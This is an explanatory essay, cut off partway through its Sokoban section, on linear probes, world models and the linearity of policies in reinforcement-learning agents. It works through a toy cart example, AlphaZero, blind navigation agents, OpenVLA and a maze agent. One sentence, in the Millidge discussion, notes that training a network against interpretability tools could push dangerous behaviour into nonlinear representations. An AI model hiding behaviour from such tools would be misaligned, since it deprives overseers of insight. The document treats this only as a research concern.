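# Linear world models in reinforcement-learning agents, and whether their policies are simple functions of latent state

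## The argument and three meanings of linear

Reinforcement learning (RL) is the branch of machine learning in which a system, called the agent, learns from reward how to act. The agent observes its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward, and over many trials it adjusts its behaviour to increase the total. In most current work the agent is a neural network, and it is hard to follow how the network gets from observation to action. But researchers have recovered facts about the environment, such as where an object is, from some of these networks by taking a weighted sum of the network's internal activity.

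If the network represents the state of the world this simply, we might hope that its rule for choosing actions from that state is simple too. RL with large networks would then reduce to linear RL, in which the agent learns only a weighted sum of given quantities, and which theorists understand much better. But "linear" has several meanings in this argument, and it is important to distinguish them.

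### A cart on a track

The standard model of an RL task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of states, actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another under each action, and rewards. One example is a cart on a straight track. Its state is a position p and a velocity v, both whole numbers. The agent can push left (a = −1), coast (a = 0) or push right (a = +1). After each step, the new position is p + v and the new velocity is v + a. The reward at each step is −p², so the agent does best by keeping the cart at rest at the origin.

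A policy is the agent's rule for turning what it has observed into an action, or into a probability for each action. Suppose the cart stands still at p = 2 and the policy pushes left, coasts for a step, then pushes right. The cart passes through (2, 0), (2, −1) and (1, −1) and stops at (0, 0), with rewards of −4, −4, −1 and then 0 at every later step. The value function gives the expected total of future rewards from a state, with later rewards discounted. At a discount of 0.9 per step, the value of (2, 0) under this policy is −4 − 0.9 × 4 − 0.81 × 1 = −8.41. A policy that always coasts would leave the cart at p = 2, for a value of −40. Q denotes the value of taking a given action in a given state.

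Model-free methods learn a policy or a value function directly from experience. Q-learning moves its estimate of Q after each step towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best next action, while policy-gradient methods raise the probability of actions that turned out better than expected. Model-based methods also plan with a model of how states follow from actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) point out in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* that the designers of a model-based system decide where the model sits. The harder case is a network without a built-in model, which may still have developed an internal representation of its environment.

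We can look for that picture in the latent state, written z. This is the vector of activations, at some named layer, in which the network summarises its situation.

### Three things that can be linear

- Linear decoding: a linear map recovers facts about the environment from z.
- Linear dynamics: the next latent state is z′ = Az + Ba, where A and B are fixed matrices and a is the action.
- Linear readout: the policy's score for each action, or its value estimates, are a linear function of z.

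(A constant offset is allowed in all three.)

If the cart's network simply has z = (p, v), it has linear decoding and linear dynamics. It can have linear readout too. Give "push left" the score p + 2v, "push right" the score −(p + 2v) and "coast" the score 0.5, and let the agent take the highest. This policy produces exactly the run described above. But small changes to the latent state or the task break one property and leave others standing:

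| Latent state | Task | Decoding of p and v | Dynamics | Action scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (p, v) | stop at the origin | linear | linear | linear |
| (p, v), with walls that bounce the cart back | stop at the origin | linear | not linear | linear |
| (p, v) | coast, and sound a horn only within one unit of the origin | linear | linear | not linear |
| p + 2v | stop at the origin | impossible | not linear | linear |
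| v | stop anywhere | impossible for p | linear | linear |

The horn matters most for the argument. When the cart is at rest, the horn should sound at p = 0 and stay silent at p = −2 and p = 2. If the score for sounding it minus the score for silence is linear in p, the difference at 0 is the average of the differences at −2 and 2. Both must be negative for the horn to stay silent there, so the difference at 0 is also negative and the horn can't sound. The right policy is therefore not a linear function of the state, even though the network represents the full state in the simplest possible form.

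Adding p² to the latent state fixes this, since 1.5 − p² is then a linear score that works. But the dynamics are then no longer linear, because the next value of p² is p² + 2pv + v², which is not linear in (p, v, p²). If we keep adding coordinates until every possible state has its own (a "one-hot" code), any policy becomes linear, so we learn nothing about a policy from the fact that it is linear.

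The latent state z = p + 2v fails in the opposite way. The states (p, v) = (2, 0) and (0, 1) both give z = 2, so position and velocity can't be recovered from z, even though z is enough to compute the policy. Nothing evident in training on reward alone would make a network retain more information than that.

Whether a readout is linear also depends on which quantity is being read out. Under the stopping policy, the state (2, 0) has value −8.41, (−2, 0) has the same value by symmetry, and (0, 0) has value 0. No linear function of (p, v) fits all three, so in this example the values are not linear in the latent state, although the action scores are.

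Linear dynamics can also arise outside toy examples, when an agent can't observe the whole state and benefits from tracking a belief state, the probability distribution over hidden states given everything observed so far. *Why Linear Recurrent Memory Works in Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning*, an ICML 2026 paper, constructs a linear filter that exactly reproduces the logits of this belief (the numbers that the softmax function turns into probabilities) when the hidden state moves deterministically. In the simplest case, every hidden state has exactly one successor and one predecessor. Each observation multiplies a state's probability by a likelihood, which adds to its logarithm, and each transition only moves the logarithms between states. A latent state made of these logits therefore has linear dynamics, but recovering the probabilities from it requires the softmax, which is nonlinear.

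Finally, linear RL means RL in which the agent learns only a linear function of given features. *Representation based RL* (2024), a set of MIT lecture slides, presents RL with linear representations as the solution to the difficulties of both model-free and model-based methods. Neuroscientists use the term differently. In *Composing the value signal for dopamine-mediated learning*, "linear reinforcement learning" is a framework that adds a penalty for departing from a default policy.

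### Probes and their controls

Researchers test for linear decoding with a linear probe. They freeze the network, run it through many situations, and record z at some layer together with the true value y of some fact, such as the ball's position. Then they fit weights that predict y from z. The usual choice, ridge regression, also penalises large weights so that the fit relies less on noise. The score, on situations left out of the fit, is

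R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ŷ is the prediction and ȳ the average of y. A perfect probe scores 1, and a probe no better than always guessing the average scores 0.

A high score from a linear probe shows that the information is present and linearly readable. After a low score, the information may be absent or may be encoded nonlinearly. To distinguish these cases, researchers fit a second probe, a small neural network called a multilayer perceptron (MLP), to the same activations. If the MLP scores 0.9 and the linear probe 0.3, the information is present but not linearly readable. Zhang made this comparison in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) on IRIS and DIAMOND, two networks that learn to simulate Atari games. The MLP probes scored only marginally higher than the linear ones, so Zhang concludes that the representations are approximately linear.

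Zhang's protocol also has three controls, each of which rules out a trivial explanation for a high score. The first fits the probe to the raw pixels, in case the fact was linearly readable before the network processed them. For example, if the cart's network receives the last two positions and the last push as its input, the current velocity is the newer position minus the older one, plus the push, so a linear probe of the raw input would score a perfect 1. The second fits the probe to an untrained network with random weights, because a large random transformation of the input can make many things linearly readable by luck. The third shuffles the labels so that each z is paired with a random y, and any remaining score comes from the probe's own flexibility.

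### When a network has a world model

Even a probe that passes all its controls establishes only that the information is there. Li and colleagues set out what else a researcher should check before saying that a network has learned a world model and uses it. They cut the network at a layer into two functions, f₁ from the input X to the activations Z, and f₂ from Z to the output Y. The world W produces the input through some observation function α, such as a camera. Then Z contains a world model M if there is a simple map g, typically linear, such that

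g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w) for every state w of the world,

where φ₁ is a simple or humanly understandable description of the world, like "position and velocity". In words, reading M off the activations gives the same answer as looking at the world and describing it. Both maps have to be simple, since otherwise any function of Z would count as a model of something.

This alone admits trivial cases, so Li and colleagues add further conditions:

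- The model is learned if no equally simple map gets M from the raw input.
- It is emergent if no equally simple map gets M from the output.
- It is causal if some varying aspect of the output is a function of M.
- It is causally complete if M determines the whole output, so that f₂ = φ₂ ∘ g for some function φ₂.
- It is local if all this holds only for some states of the world.

The cart's latent state p + 2v fails the test for emergence, because the action scores contain the same number. The causal condition requires the network to use its world model, since a network could hold a perfect one in half of its activations and compute its output from the other half. Li and colleagues illustrate this condition with a network that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. Its developers found one neuron that tracked whether the review was positive. The network wrote negative text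 when they fixed that neuron at 0 and positive text when they fixed it at 1. So the neuron is a causal model of the reviewer's mood, though an incomplete one, since mood alone doesn't determine the next character.

The equations need to hold only approximately, so a network that combines a world model with rough shortcuts can still satisfy them. Li and colleagues cite Othello-GPT, a network trained on moves from the board game Othello, as an example. They suspect that researchers will find at most local models in general-purpose systems. Their criteria cover only the state of the world and leave the effects of actions to later work, so a network can meet all of them without having linear dynamics.

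### The argument, step by step

With these terms the argument runs as follows.

1. At some layer, the network encodes the state of its environment linearly.
2. The policy is close to a linear function of that code.
3. So RL has only a linear function left to learn.
4. So a person can read the policy, and edit it, as a list of weights on concepts.

The cart shows why a linear policy is attractive, because a reader can roughly predict the effect of changing a weight without running the cart. With three actions and two variables, the whole policy is nine numbers (two weights and an offset for each action). Under the score p + 2v, the agent brakes against velocity twice as strongly as it corrects position. Halving the weight on velocity should therefore make the cart brake too late. Under the score p + v, the cart starting from (2, 0) does brake too late, and it swings between 2 and −2 forever.

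This would be very useful for a powerful system. *World-Model Interpretability Is All We Need* argues that being able to read and edit an advanced AI's world model would be enough for robust alignment, even if its plans and values stayed opaque. Its main reason is that human values concern highly abstract things, and it is hard to direct an AI at them without access to its internal concepts. If the four-step argument is correct, researchers could access both those concepts and the weights the policy places on them.

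None of the steps follows automatically from the one before. The horn shows that a linear code doesn't guarantee a linear policy. If the code stays fixed during RL, a linear policy means that RL has only a linear function to learn, but if reward also trains the earlier layers, RL learns the nonlinear part as well. The argument therefore better fits networks that first learn to predict a large body of data and only then undergo RL, as language models do. Weights on activations are weights on concepts only if the policy uses the directions that encode those concepts. In terms of Li and colleagues' criteria, the argument needs a causally complete, or nearly causally complete, world model whose φ₂ is also linear, which is a stronger condition than any of the criteria.

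The claim about policies is also trivially true if the latent state is taken to be the last hidden layer. Most policy networks end in a linear layer, which multiplies the last hidden activations by a matrix to get the action scores. Linear readout from that hidden layer therefore holds for practically every such network, trained or untrained, good or bad. It holds, for example, for a network that plays the horn task by computing 1.5 − p² in its middle layers and passing the result on. The policy is linear in that result but not in position, and the weight on the result shows only that the network sounds the horn when its earlier layers have determined that it should.

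The claim is nontrivial only for an earlier layer where probes and interventions show that the network represents the world. A researcher can test it by fitting a linear map from that layer to the action scores, replacing the layers in between with that map, and measuring how much reward the agent still collects.

### Where the argument comes from

Nobody seems to have published the four steps as one argument. The parts appear most clearly in posts and comments by Beren Millidge, who writes on machine learning and neuroscience. In *Deep learning models might be secretly (almost) linear*, Millidge (2023) proposed that the internal representations of neural networks are nearly linear, and called the idea "pretty speculative". The evidence in the post is circumstantial and mostly comes from outside RL. In image generators, moving along certain directions in latent space adds features such as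 sunglasses or long hair. Linear probes work fairly well, averaging the weights of different fine-tuned models can produce a working model, and removing a linear subspace can often remove a concept. When pressed by a commenter, Millidge guessed that networks are "90% linear" in their features and called the number "completely uncalibrated".

The RL half of the argument is in Millidge's *My path to prosaic alignment and open questions* (2023). A network first learns to predict a huge body of human data, and so acquires latent concepts such as kindness and morality. RL then builds on that latent space, which reward models and value functions use as their "base ontology". This should make it easy to specify rewards in terms of those concepts. Millidge doesn't say in the post that the policy or the value function is linear. In a comment elsewhere, Millidge described the same design in RL terms: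 the actor (which chooses actions) and the critic (which estimates value) perform model-free RL over the latent space of an unsupervised world model.

These texts support the claim about encoding and the claim that RL builds on that encoding. They don't support the claim that the policy is linear in it, and one of Millidge's clarifications suggests otherwise. When a commenter asked whether activations, weights, or something else was supposed to be linear, Millidge described the network as a nonlinear encoder from the input to a latent space, followed by a nonlinear decoder from the latent space to the output. The latent space is linear in the sense that one can add and scale its vectors and the decoder turns the result into the corresponding mix of features. For a policy network, the decoder is the policy, so the second step of the argument could be false even if Millidge's hypothesis is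 entirely right.

The same clarification answers the objection of a commenter who called the evidence "a big non sequitur" and proposed testing whether an image classifier f gives f(x + y) close to f(x) + f(y). Everyone in the thread who discussed this test, including Millidge, agreed that networks aren't linear from input to output, so the test doesn't address the hypothesis.

Other objections are stronger. One commenter cited work on erasing concepts from representations, which found that the encodings have nonlinear components. Even a nonlinear eraser removes only some of these, and a different nonlinear method can still recover the concept. The same commenter disputed one of Millidge's explanations for linearity, that very large networks change so little during training that they behave like linear approximations around their starting point. In realistic networks the relevant quantities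 keep changing throughout training, and the approximation predicts worse scaling than the networks achieve. Millidge conceded that this explanation is bad in its specifics. Another commenter reported that the direction that best encodes a given concept seems to turn slightly at every layer, so that two such directions 15 layers apart have a cosine similarity below 0.5 (1 would mean the same direction). The linear code therefore differs between layers, which is another reason to specify the layer when describing one.

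A commenter in the thread also argued in favour of linear storage. A network stores many more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts overlap a little and interfere. If the response to a concept were strongly nonlinear, the concept's effect would depend on which overlapping concepts were active at the same time. Linear storage should tolerate this interference better. The commenter suspected that a proof exists but didn't have one.

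One commenter wrote that machine-learning researchers know linear algebra better than any other tool, and that this familiarity may make everything look linear. Millidge's own post lists this as the failure case, in which people find linear features because those are the ones they can perceive, and miss the rest. It adds that training a network against interpretability tools could push dangerous behaviour into nonlinear representations. Comparing linear probes with MLP probes partly addresses the concern that researchers miss nonlinear features, but only for facts they have already thought of and labelled.

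## Linear probes of networks trained by reward

Othello-GPT and the network that tracked the sentiment of Amazon reviews learned by predicting the next symbol, and IRIS and DIAMOND learned by predicting what happens next in Atari games. Their linear codes are therefore little evidence of whether learning from reward also produces a linear code for the state of the environment. To find out, researchers have to probe agents that learned from reward.

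### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that plays chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level. Its neural network takes a board position and outputs a value (the expected result of the game) and a policy (a probability for each move). A search procedure, Monte Carlo tree search, then uses these outputs to explore possible continuations and choose a move. The network starts with random weights and learns from games the program plays against itself. Training moves the network's value towards the actual result of each game, and its move probabilities towards those produced by the search.

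Reward affects the policy only indirectly, through the search. But the network is never trained on human games, so any human concept inside it can't have come from human data.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021), in *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, looked for chess concepts after each of the network's 20 blocks of layers, at many points over a million training steps. They defined a concept as any function that assigns a number to a board position. They took many concepts from the code of Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose hand-written evaluation function scores features such as material, mobility and king safety. They wrote 116 more, such as whether a position contains a fork or a pin. For each concept, they fitted a linear probe on up to 100,000 positions from human games and scored it on positions it had not seen. Each block outputs 16,384 activations,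 enough for a probe to overfit badly, so they penalised the absolute size of the probe's weights, which drives most weights to zero.

The hardest target was Stockfish's total score for the position. At block 10, the probes' R² was very low early in training, began to climb only after 16,000 steps, and was above 0.75 from 64,000 steps onwards. Because the network starts from random weights, the low early R² also serves as the untrained-network control. McGrath and colleagues also trained probes on the raw board input and probes to predict random numbers as controls. Many concepts were easier to predict from the activations than from the board. Others, such as the number of pieces of a given kind a player has, could be read from the board itself and at every layer, so a high probe score for them is not evidence of what the network learned.

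One probed concept is whether the opponent threatens checkmate on the next move. The probe's accuracy rises with depth throughout the network, so the network itself seems to compute at least one move ahead rather than relying on the search for all lookahead. The current board determines whether the threat exists, so this result counts as linear decoding and has no bearing on linear dynamics.

Several concepts involving pawns had low scores everywhere, and a few concepts stayed near zero. For threats and for the difference in piece counts, scores peaked at an early block and then dropped sharply. Without a nonlinear probe, McGrath and colleagues couldn't tell whether the later blocks discard this information after using it or encode it nonlinearly.

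A low score from their kind of probe doesn't imply that the network's code is nonlinear. They give a hypothetical example in which the network has one activation per square, and switches on the one under the opponent's queen whenever the queen can be captured. Adding up the 64 activations would give a perfect linear probe. But the penalty on weights leads the fitted probe to use only the squares where queens are often captured, so it misses possible captures on the other squares and scores below 1.

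A probe's errors can also come from the label. McGrath and colleagues inspected the worst 0.05% of the probe's predictions of Stockfish's score. Twelve of these rated White's position higher than Stockfish did, and in all 12 White could take Black's queen. Stockfish's evaluation function can leave out the imminent loss of a queen because its search plays exchanges out before evaluating the position. AlphaZero's search may stop in the middle of an exchange, so it helps if its network accounts for the capture. In these cases the network apparently represents something slightly different from Stockfish's score, and arguably more useful.

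McGrath and colleagues also ran a regression that bears on the second step of the argument, the linear readout. They approximated AlphaZero's value output as tanh(w·c + b), where c is a list of concept values for the position and w is a list of their weights. The tanh only squeezes its input into the range −1 to 1, as the network's own last step does. When c held only the differences in piece counts, the weights converged to roughly the piece values that beginners learn. When c held broader concepts, material began to matter at about 16,000 training steps, and king safety, threats and mobility from about 32,000.

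These weights don't show that the value function is linear, though. The inputs were concepts computed from the board, not probe directions, and a regression also returns sensible-looking weights for strongly nonlinear functions. To support the argument, we would need to know how much of the value the formula captures, which can't be determined from the weights alone.

### Concept vectors without labels

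All of these probes need a label, so they can only find concepts that somebody has already programmed. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, tried to find concepts that humans don't have. They used AlphaZero's search in place of labels. From a given position, the search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rejects. Let z⁺ₜ be the activations after t moves of the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the same for a rejected one. They then look for the vector v with the smallest total absolute weight such that

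v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every step t.

In words, v is a direction along which the preferred line scores higher throughout, such as "my pieces are active". They reverse the inequality for plans that avoid something. (The vector v = 0 satisfies every inequality as written, so in practice the method needs a margin or a fixed scale.)

Finding such a vector is weak evidence by itself. If a line is 20 moves deep and the search gives rejected lines from 15 different points along it, there are about 300 inequalities. A vector of about 16,000 weights can almost always satisfy 300 inequalities, whatever the network has learned. Schut and colleagues therefore keep a vector only if positions that exemplify it help another AI agent learn to play similar positions. Positions chosen with a random vector don't have this effect. They also require the vector to contain information specific to AlphaZero's games as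 opposed to human ones. They showed four top grandmasters example positions for the concepts that passed both tests, and the grandmasters' moves afterwards agreed with AlphaZero's more often.

This is good evidence that some directions in AlphaZero's latent space correspond to useful and teachable ideas. But the method assumes that concepts are linear, so it can't test whether AlphaZero's concepts are linear in general. Schut and colleagues call this assumption strong and accept that they may miss concepts that are encoded nonlinearly. They call their concepts "dynamic" because each one concerns a sequence of positions. However, they feed every position in the sequence to the network and compare the resulting activations, without predicting later activations from earlier ones, so the method doesn't test whether the latent dynamics are linear.

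### Agents that have to remember

A linear representation of the state is a stronger finding when an agent sees only part of its environment than when it sees everything, as in chess. With only a partial view, the agent must assemble the state from past observations.

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained an agent to navigate 3D scans of real houses without vision. At each step, the agent receives the coordinates of its goal and its own position and heading. It can move forward 25 cm, turn by 10° or stop. Its network is an LSTM, a standard recurrent network, with a memory of 3,072 numbers. They used a policy-gradient algorithm and rewarded the agent for getting closer to the goal and reaching it. In houses it had never visited, the agent reached the goal 95% of the time, mostly by bumping into walls and following them.

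The agent has no collision sensor. Wijmans and colleagues fitted a linear classifier to its memory to predict whether the last action had caused a collision, and it was right on 98% of held-out cases. A classifier restricted to the ten most useful of the memory's 3,072 numbers was right on 96%. They compare this with 50% for random guessing, which is a weak baseline because always giving the more common answer would score higher if collisions were rare or very frequent.

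A raw-input baseline would be more informative here, and we can partly work out what it would show. Suppose a linear probe sees the agent's last two positions and headings, and consider three cases at the same spot:

- The agent faces east and moves 25 cm east.
- The agent faces west and moves 25 cm west.
- The agent faces north, hits a wall head-on and doesn't move.

If headings are measured in degrees, with east at 0°, north at 90° and west at 180°, the inputs in the third case are the average of those in the first two. So a linear score for "collision" that is negative in the first two cases must also be negative in the third, as with the horn in the cart example. No linear probe of the raw input gets all three right. The linear probe's near-perfect score on the memory therefore reflects a nonlinear computation by the network, which stores the result in a form that a linear probe can read.

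Wijmans and colleagues also used the agent's memory at the end of a run to predict a map of which parts of the floor within 2.5 m of its path were free and which were blocked. The average intersection over union, which is the area the predicted and true maps share divided by the area that either covers, was 32.5%. It was 12.5% when they used the memory of an untrained network moved along the same path.

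This result is evidence of a world model, and is often cited as such, but it isn't evidence of a linear one. Wijmans and colleagues used a separate "decoding network" for the map, and they draw a conclusion about linear separability only for collisions. Some of the information in the map also comes from the decoder itself. For example, if the agent has travelled close to one wall, the decoder predicts a second wall parallel to it, because houses have corridors. Wijmans and colleagues note that the agent's memory is necessary but not sufficient for such predictions.

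They also checked whether the memory contains something like a map by training another blind agent, which started with the first agent's final memory and had to make the same journey. On success weighted by path efficiency, which is 100% if the agent always succeeds by the shortest route, the first agent scored 62.9% and the second 85.0%. A fairer comparison is with agents trained in the same way but given an empty memory or one from an untrained network, and the second agent scored 13 points higher than those. The first agent's memory was equally useful for the journey back. Another network can therefore use the information in the memory, but that network is nonlinear, so the result doesn't show that the information is encoded linearly.

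The agents didn't retain everything about their surroundings. If an agent had taken a detour that looped back on itself, its positions during the detour were harder to decode from memory afterwards. When Wijmans and colleagues gave agents a depth camera, they found no convincing evidence of a map in memory. They conjecture that maps emerge only when the task has no easier solution. This fits the earlier point that training on reward alone doesn't evidently lead a network to retain more than its policy needs. If the conjecture is right, we shouldn't expect a more capable agent with better sensors to have a more complete world model in its memory.

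Jaderberg and colleagues (2019) decoded facts about the game from agents that had learned to play capture the flag in a 3D environment. Hennig and colleagues (2023) studied recurrent networks trained by temporal-difference learning, which updates the values of states much as Q-learning updates Q. They found that the activity of these networks encodes belief states, which assign a probability b(s) to each hidden state s. This would help the networks estimate value. If v(s) is the expected future reward from s, and the agent's actions play no role, then the correct value estimate is the sum of b(s)v(s) over all hidden states, which is linear in the belief. Many different beliefs give the same sum, so a network that encodes the belief contains more information than its current output requires, perhaps because it needs the belief to update its estimate after the next observation.

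### Change over time

The results so far concern the present state or the recent past. They do not address whether an agent's latent state also has linear dynamics. *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA* (Molinari, Nevali and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to addressing this. OpenVLA is a 7-billion-parameter model that takes a camera image and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot arm.

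OpenVLA was trained by behavioural cloning, which is supervised learning to copy the actions in a large collection of robot demonstrations. The paper explains this in its background section, but it counts behavioural cloning as a special case of policy-based RL and so describes OpenVLA as trained with policy-based, model-free RL. That description is misleading. It has some basis, since a policy-gradient method reduces to copying if every demonstrated action counts as equally good. But the reward is then the same constant everywhere, and the network learns nothing from it. The study therefore can't show how reward affects a network's representations. It is still worth going through because it includes a linear probe, a nonlinear probe and an input baseline.

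The target is a change in the model's own image embedding, which is the vector that its image encoder produces, averaged over the patches of the image. If eₜ is the embedding at step t, the probe has to predict eₜ₊ₖ − eₜ from activations at step t, for K of 1, 3, 10 or 30 steps. Molinari and colleagues took activations from layers 7, 15, 22 and 30, on 400 episodes from four suites of simulated tasks. The best probe for each combination was always a linear one, with these R² values on test data:

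| Task suite | K = 1 | K = 3 | K = 10 | K = 30 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Goal | 0.11 | 0.21 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| Object | 0.18 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Spatial | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.47 | 0.62 |

Molinari and colleagues compared linear and MLP probes in 48 settings. The linear probe scored higher in 42 of them and the MLP in 6. Thirteen of the differences were significant at the 95% level, all in favor of the linear probe. The baseline was a linear or MLP probe that received the current embedding eₜ instead of the activations. It scored lower than the best activation probe in all 16 cells of the table, in most cases with non-overlapping confidence intervals. The usual interpretation of such results is that the network computed the information and represents it linearly.

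I think the second half of that reading is better supported than the first. An MLP can represent any linear function, so when it does worse than a linear probe, the cause is how the MLP was fitted, not how the agent's network encodes the information. Molinari and colleagues acknowledge that 400 episodes may be too few for the MLPs. A larger dataset could reveal nonlinear information that these probes missed.

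The R² values themselves are also less impressive than they look, because a probe can predict a change without any knowledge of the future. If a cart's position varies around 0 and it is now at 4, a good guess is that it will later be closer to 0, so its position will change by up to −4. More precisely, suppose a coordinate of the embedding has the same variance σ² at both times, and a correlation of ρ between them. The change then has variance 2σ²(1 − ρ). The best linear guess from the current value is −(1 − ρ) times its distance from the average, which explains (1 − ρ)²σ² of that variance. Dividing one by the other gives

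R² = (1 − ρ)/2.

R² is 0.1 when ρ = 0.8 and 0.5 when ρ = 0. As K grows, the two embeddings become less alike, so ρ falls and R² rises, which is the pattern in the table. Molinari and colleagues instead attribute the rise to noise that dominates over single steps and averages out over longer intervals. Both effects may be present. Their permutation tests, which shuffle the labels, can't distinguish these explanations, because the true change is correlated with the current state.

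The embedding baseline controls for this effect, since its probe has eₜ as input. The relevant measure is therefore the gap between the activations and the baseline, not the values in the table. The comparison slightly favours the activations, because their best score comes from a larger pool of probes. In 12 of the 16 cells, the best probe received the embedding along with the activations. This fairly tests whether the activations add anything, but the resulting R² doesn't measure the activations alone.

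If the gap is real, OpenVLA's activations contain linearly readable information about what the camera will see next if the robot continues its current behavior. This is weaker than having linear dynamics, z′ = Az + Ba, which would give the correct next state for any action a. A probe could succeed by detecting which movement is already under way, without any information about what a different action would do.

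Molinari and colleagues support their approach with a theorem based on the Koopman operator, which describes nonlinear dynamics as a linear map on functions of the state but in general needs infinitely many functions. They prove that predictions from a growing set of such functions converge to the truth as the number of functions and the amount of data go to infinity. This resembles the one-hot code, in which everything becomes linear once there are enough coordinates. The theorem applies to any set of functions that meets its conditions, whether or not training produced them, so it gives no reason to expect that OpenVLA's few thousand activations per layer are a good set.

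In an early checkpoint of the model, the activations sometimes did worse than the embeddings. In versions fine-tuned on the test tasks, the activations had a smaller advantage over the embeddings than in the main model. This suggests that the predictive information came from broad training on many demonstrations.

### What a probe score leaves open

How much a probe finds depends on the probe. *Grid or Nodes?* (McMillen and Yilmaz, 2026) gives an example, though its network was trained to predict camera frames rather than to maximize reward. The network, FloWM, stores its memory as a grid of cells that corresponds to the floor of a room where six blocks slide around. It receives 70 frames, then has to predict later ones without further input. McMillen and Yilmaz then used two probes to predict the exact cell of each block. One applied the same small linear map to each cell's own features.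 The other was a convolutional network that took the whole grid as input and had about 7 million parameters, more than half as many as FloWM.

The linear probe found 95.7% of the blocks that the camera would have had in view, and the convolutional probe found 96.5%. For blocks out of view, the linear probe found only 66.1%, compared with 88.6% for the convolutional one, so the memory looks almost perfectly linear only for blocks in view. The 22.5-point gap may reflect information that is encoded nonlinearly, or that is spread linearly over neighbouring cells outside the linear probe's reach. McMillen and Yilmaz point out that their two probes differ in both reach and capacity, so the comparison can't separate these explanations. The map decoder for the blind agents needs similar caution because it is also a trained network and can compute part of the map itself.

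A second limit is that the network may not use what the probe finds. McGrath and colleagues state that their method measures correlation. A probe for "the queen can be captured" might detect something that usually goes with it, such as a queen standing on an open line, and testing on new positions from the same kind of games wouldn't reveal the mistake. Changing one concept at a time to see how the output changes is difficult because chess concepts are entangled. For example, moving a queen out of danger when it is pinned in front of its king also exposes the king to check. Changing the activations directly avoids this problem, but may create activations that no real position produces, causing the later layers to output nonsense.

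Ten numbers in the blind agent's memory are enough for a classifier to detect collisions. The agent may use these numbers to follow walls, but the classifier doesn't establish this. It also doesn't show what the other 3,062 numbers are for, or whether the policy depends on them linearly.

This last gap matters most for the argument that RL reduces to linear RL, because probes test only for features that somebody has labelled. McGrath and colleagues could probe for hundreds of features because chess programmers had spent decades writing them down, and most environments have no such list. Schut and colleagues searched without labels, but their method could find only linear directions. An agent's latent state could therefore encode every probed feature linearly and still carry part of its policy in a nonlinear code that nobody looked for. One could test this by deleting everything in the latent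 state except the probed directions and measuring how well the agent still plays.

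## Interventions on linearly coded state

Deleting part of an agent's latent state to see whether it still plays well is one kind of intervention. A more selective kind changes a single variable. Researchers take the direction w that seems to encode some fact, add a multiple of it to the activations,

z′ = z + αw,

and let the later layers run as usual. If the network uses w to represent the fact, it should now behave as if the fact had changed.

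In the cart example, the latent state is (p, v), pushing left scores p + 2v, and coasting scores 0.5. When the cart is at rest at the origin, pushing left scores 0, so the agent coasts. If we add 2 to the position coordinate of the latent state, pushing left scores 2, so the agent pushes left, as it would if the cart were at p = 2.

A direction that is good for reading a variable can be bad for changing it. Suppose one activation encodes the cart's position with some noise and affects the policy, while a second encodes it almost exactly but has no downstream effect. The most accurate probe relies mainly on the second, with weights of, say, 0.1 and 0.9. The smallest change that raises this probe's output by 1 moves the first activation by only 0.12 and the second by 1.10. The policy's output hardly changes, even though the policy depends on position. A failed intervention is therefore weak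 evidence that the network does not use the variable.

A successful intervention needs to be compared with controls, above all shifts of the same length in random directions. A large enough shift in any direction can disturb a network, so the result means little if random shifts work equally well. The researcher also has to check that the agent's behaviour changes in a way that fits the variable's new value, since a damaged agent behaves differently too. Testing several values of α helps because small shifts may do nothing and large ones may break the network.

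### The maze agent

An early example is *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), which studied an agent that learned from reward to find cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always in the top-right part. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent sometimes went to it and sometimes to the top-right corner.

About halfway through the network, the activations form 128 channels, each a 16 × 16 grid that covers the maze. By looking at them, Mini and colleagues found 11 channels that track the location of the cheese. They then replaced the activations in these channels with activations from a different maze. The agent's most likely action at a key junction changed in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was somewhere else in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The same-place replacement is a good control because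 its activations are just as foreign but don't move the cheese. The 11% also shows that the channels carry some information besides the cheese's location.

Mini and colleagues also set just one of the 32,768 activations to a high value, which often made the agent head for the corresponding part of the maze. They measured this effect with the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the direct path to the target. On 13 × 13 mazes, it averaged 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. Moving the actual cheese worked better still, so other parts of the network must also track the cheese. They also changed the agent's behaviour by adding or subtracting "steering vectors", which they built by combining activations from different runs of the network.

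The cheese's location is probably easy to read from the image itself, so a probe for it would have shown little about what the network learned. The interventions, however, show that the policy uses these particular activations.

### Plans in a Sokoban agent

The most detailed work of this kind concerns Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an 8 × 8 grid with walls. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies an agent that learned the game by a model-free method and, unlike AlphaZero, has no built-in search.

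Its network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), designed by Guez and colleagues. A ConvLSTM is a recurrent network whose memory is a grid. Each update combines a square's memory with that of its neighbours, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The agent has three ConvLSTM layers, each storing 32 numbers per square, and runs through them three times before every move, for a total of nine layers of computation.

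Bush and colleagues fitted probes to predict two labels for each square. One is the direction in which the agent will next move onto the square, and the other is the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either label can also be "never". Each probe takes as input only the 32 activations at one square in one layer, so it has 160 weights. Since most squares are labelled "never", they scored the probes by F1, which combines precision and recall, averaged over the five classes. For the second layer, this average is 0.93 for box pushes and 0.86 for agent moves.

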